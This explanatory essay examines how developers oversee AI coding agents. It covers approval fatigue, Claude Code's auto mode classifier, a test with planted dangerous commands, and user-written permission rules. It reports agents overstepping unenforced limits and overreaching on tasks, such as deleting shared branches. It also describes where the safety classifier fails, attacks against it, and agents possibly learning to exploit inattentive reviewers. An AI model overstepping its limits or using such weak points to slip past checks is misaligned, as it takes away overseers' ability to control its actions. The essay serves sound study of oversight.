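### What a coding agent does

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The agent searches the project, reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries something else. The agent chooses each step based on the result of the last, so nobody lists the steps beforehand. Its behaviour can also change when its maker releases a new model.

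Developers can usually undo a bad edit easily because they keep earlier versions of their code. But a command can do lasting damage, for instance by deleting a shared database, without leaving a trace in the code. A developer who carefully reviews the finished code may therefore never learn what the agent did while producing it.

Developers can supervise an agent in three ways. They can approve each action, which puts them in the loop. They can approve a plan and let the agent carry it out without asking about every step. Or they can set limits that an automated check enforces, which puts them on the loop, where they can watch and interrupt.

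These methods differ in how much information they give people. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file edits are the most informative things an agent can show. Most prompts in commercial products instead show a single line with the raw command. A plan is easier to judge, but the agent may depart from it later.

Limits on coding agents need enforcement, because telling an agent to leave something alone doesn't always stop it. In tests during 2026, agents sometimes went beyond limits that nothing enforced, as in 4 of 60 runs in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*.

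### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they have to approve many actions, most of them harmless. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

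The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully developers review commands. If 97 per cent of commands are safe and useful, a perfectly attentive developer would approve 97 per cent of them. Developers also have more reasons to reject a plan, and may turn down a safe one because they prefer another approach. Still, people probably do read plans more carefully than commands, because a plan involves a bigger decision and is written in plainer language.

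Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. In practice, these users are choosing between an automated check and no check.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user can't tell from a script's name what it will delete. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

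### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an action:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them.
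3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier, a separate use of a language model that allows or blocks the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks the actions the first one flagged. In a test on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4 per cent.

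More than twenty standard rules specify what to block, such as permanently destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or skipping a safety check. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

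Claude Code's auto mode is a form of adaptive automation because it returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user.

The developer then faces the kind of takeover Bainbridge warned about, after a period when they may not have been watching. But the agent waits for an answer, so the developer can read back through the session first. Neither Adams in the X-15 nor the 737 MAX crews had time for such a review. However, only blocked actions count towards the return to manual approval, so if the classifier wrongly allows every dangerous action, the developer never gets a prompt.

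Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Large organisations initially had to switch it on, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Users can still choose manual approval, but new users now start on the loop without having chosen to.

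### A test with planted commands

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode on the same commands:

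| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone, and let 110 through.

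People contributed little because they blocked few commands and tended to miss the same ones as the check. They blocked 15 per cent of the commands the check blocked and only 5 per cent of those it allowed.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83 per cent of them even early in a session.

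The test measured only how many harmful actions were blocked, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. By the accuracy formula for AI advice, a reviewer's value also depends on how many right answers they overturn. The earlier figure of one harmless action blocked in 250 suggests that auto mode doesn't block indiscriminately. A wrong block also does little harm, since the agent can usually try another way.

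### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic designed the test and chose what to publish, and it has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let the agent work for longer. It also published some unfavourable figures, including those from a test in which the same system did much worse.

The testers had no project of their own at stake. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully, though higher stakes may help less than one would hope. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

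The planted commands may also have been easier for the automated check to catch, because they were clearly dangerous and probably had little to do with the tester's task. A real agent usually goes too far while working on the user's task, so its action looks more reasonable. Anthropic collected 52 such actions from its staff's sessions and found that an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

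*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test that was harder still. Claude Code was given 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed a large majority of the actions that went too far, partly because it allows edits to project files without consulting the classifier. Ji and colleagues call these tasks "a fundamentally different workload" from ordinary use, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. It shows that the check is weakest when the user hasn't made the limits clear, which is also when a person's knowledge of what they meant would be most useful.

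Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The sessions came only from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a language model graded both the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

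This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because the percentages depend on which sessions Anthropic's systems flagged. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3 per cent for manual and 2.4 per cent for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. The real difference could also reflect who uses each mode, since people working on live systems have good reason to prefer manual approval.

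Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on, and calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. This advice is consistent with the tester study if the reviewer knows the system and has only a few important actions to check. The study gives little reason to think that an ordinary user who clicks through every prompt provides the same protection.

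Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still let 11 per cent of the planted commands through (Willison, 2026). He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode protects agents from malicious instructions in the material they read.

The check is a model that Anthropic updates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught, which gives it a compatibility score of about 0.98 in Bansal and colleagues' terms. Users would have trouble learning where either version errs, because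 they see no prompt when the check wrongly allows an action.

### People who set their own rules

Anthropic wrote most of auto mode's limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people are better protected from an agent's overreach when they set the limits themselves. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated review, and some set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

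People who set their own rules blocked about 40 per cent of the actions that went too far. The automated review blocked about 14 percentage points more, and people who approved each action blocked about 20 points more. The rules failed mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

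Yan's participants who approved each action did about 5.6 points better than the automated review, although the gap could easily be chance in such a small study. They also did far better than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many safe ones. Yan's participants had also just judged examples of the kinds of action they would see. People may therefore review a short list of important decisions reasonably well, even if they are poor at finding one bad command among fifty good ones.

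Yan's result casts doubt on the premise that people can set acceptable limits in advance. The participants understood the four categories, but whether they wanted an agent to send a message depended on the message. A rule that makes the agent ask every time lets people decide case by case, but it brings back the prompts. Participants who set rules still had an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, and they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

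### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that even conscientious developers give permission prompts less attention than code. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

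Awareness of the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70 per cent against 43). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. Something else may still explain it. The result adds to doubts that the AI Act's requirement of awareness is enough to prevent automation bias.

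In the same survey, 83 per cent of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but half of all respondents both said this and rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Developers most often gave that rating to reviewing code they hadn't written. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, which benefits the person submitting them but gives somebody more to review. In the survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

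The survey relies on volunteers' own accounts of their habits, and these volunteers may not represent developers in general. It can't show how many harmful actions got through, but it is useful here because the researchers asked the same developers about both code and actions, and they were describing their own work.

### What experienced users do

New users of Claude Code let it run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds. These figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used the company's usage records from a time when manual approval was still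 the default.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that automatic approval doesn't have to end oversight. The Decoder was less impressed, remarking in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

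Some of the rise in interruptions is also to be expected when prompts are removed, because a user who lets the agent run can no longer correct it at the next prompt and has to interrupt it instead. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. When a model classified the reasons, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent were because the user already had enough help. The figures show that people are still involved, but they don't measure whether people step in at the right moments.

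The agent can also stop to ask for clarification, and on the most complex tasks Claude Code did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. As with Waymo's requests to remote assistants, this helps only with problems that the agent detects.

Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its planted-command test supports it. A better requirement would be that people can notice and stop a harmful action, although regulators would find that much harder to check than whether a prompt appeared.

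### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that, beyond tiring people, "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who oversees an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow a rapid stream of actions, and judge each request as an expert would. They can't keep this up, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time they get less practice at the work itself and lose the skill and critical judgement that oversight needs.

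Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect the agents too. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired people approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training will reward agents for producing work that looks that way, which makes careful review even less likely. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't test it.

The loop could run faster in an agent that learns from one user's decisions. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that asks for approval less often if its user has approved most earlier requests. In one test, a simulated user who approved 95 per cent of requests got fewer check-ins on low-risk plans. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Such an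 agent could treat inattention as trust and remove the prompts its user most needed to read. Hedwig limits this danger by always checking in on certain high-risk work, regardless of past approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues' claim about lasting damage has less support than their claim about attention. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, and a night's sleep might reverse it. Much of the other evidence comes from different kinds of work, such as essay writing, or from developers' accounts of their own experience. The conflicting colonoscopy studies show how hard it is to tell a lost skill from a lapse in attention. To settle the question for coding, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months and regularly test them without an agent.

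Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections in the paper, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The February usage study suggests that people do adapt, but it can't show that their new habits are safer.

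Better tools may solve part of the problem, but explanations can increase misplaced trust, and no interface can make up for an exhausting schedule. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review. This offers some support for better tools, though careful developers may simply be more likely to do both.

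The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can reliably make AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated this, and that training on people's ratings won't achieve it if the raters have stopped paying attention.

They propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The developer records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
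| Fewer, better decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Monitoring the oversight | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the overseer catches |
| Training and practice | Developers regularly do the work without an agent |
| Workload | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Job design | The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it |

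Auto mode fits the second group fairly well because it reserves people's attention for fewer decisions. But it does not keep them in practice, and users who seldom see commands may be less able to judge them when manual approval returns. Breaks would help with fatigue but not with mistakes made early in a session, when testers approved 83 per cent of dangerous commands.

Planting errors is the most useful of these remedies for checking whether oversight works, and Anthropic's experiment shows it is practical with permission prompts. An employer could run the same test on its own developers, who have real projects at stake. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Developers who expected that might block harmless commands to protect themselves.
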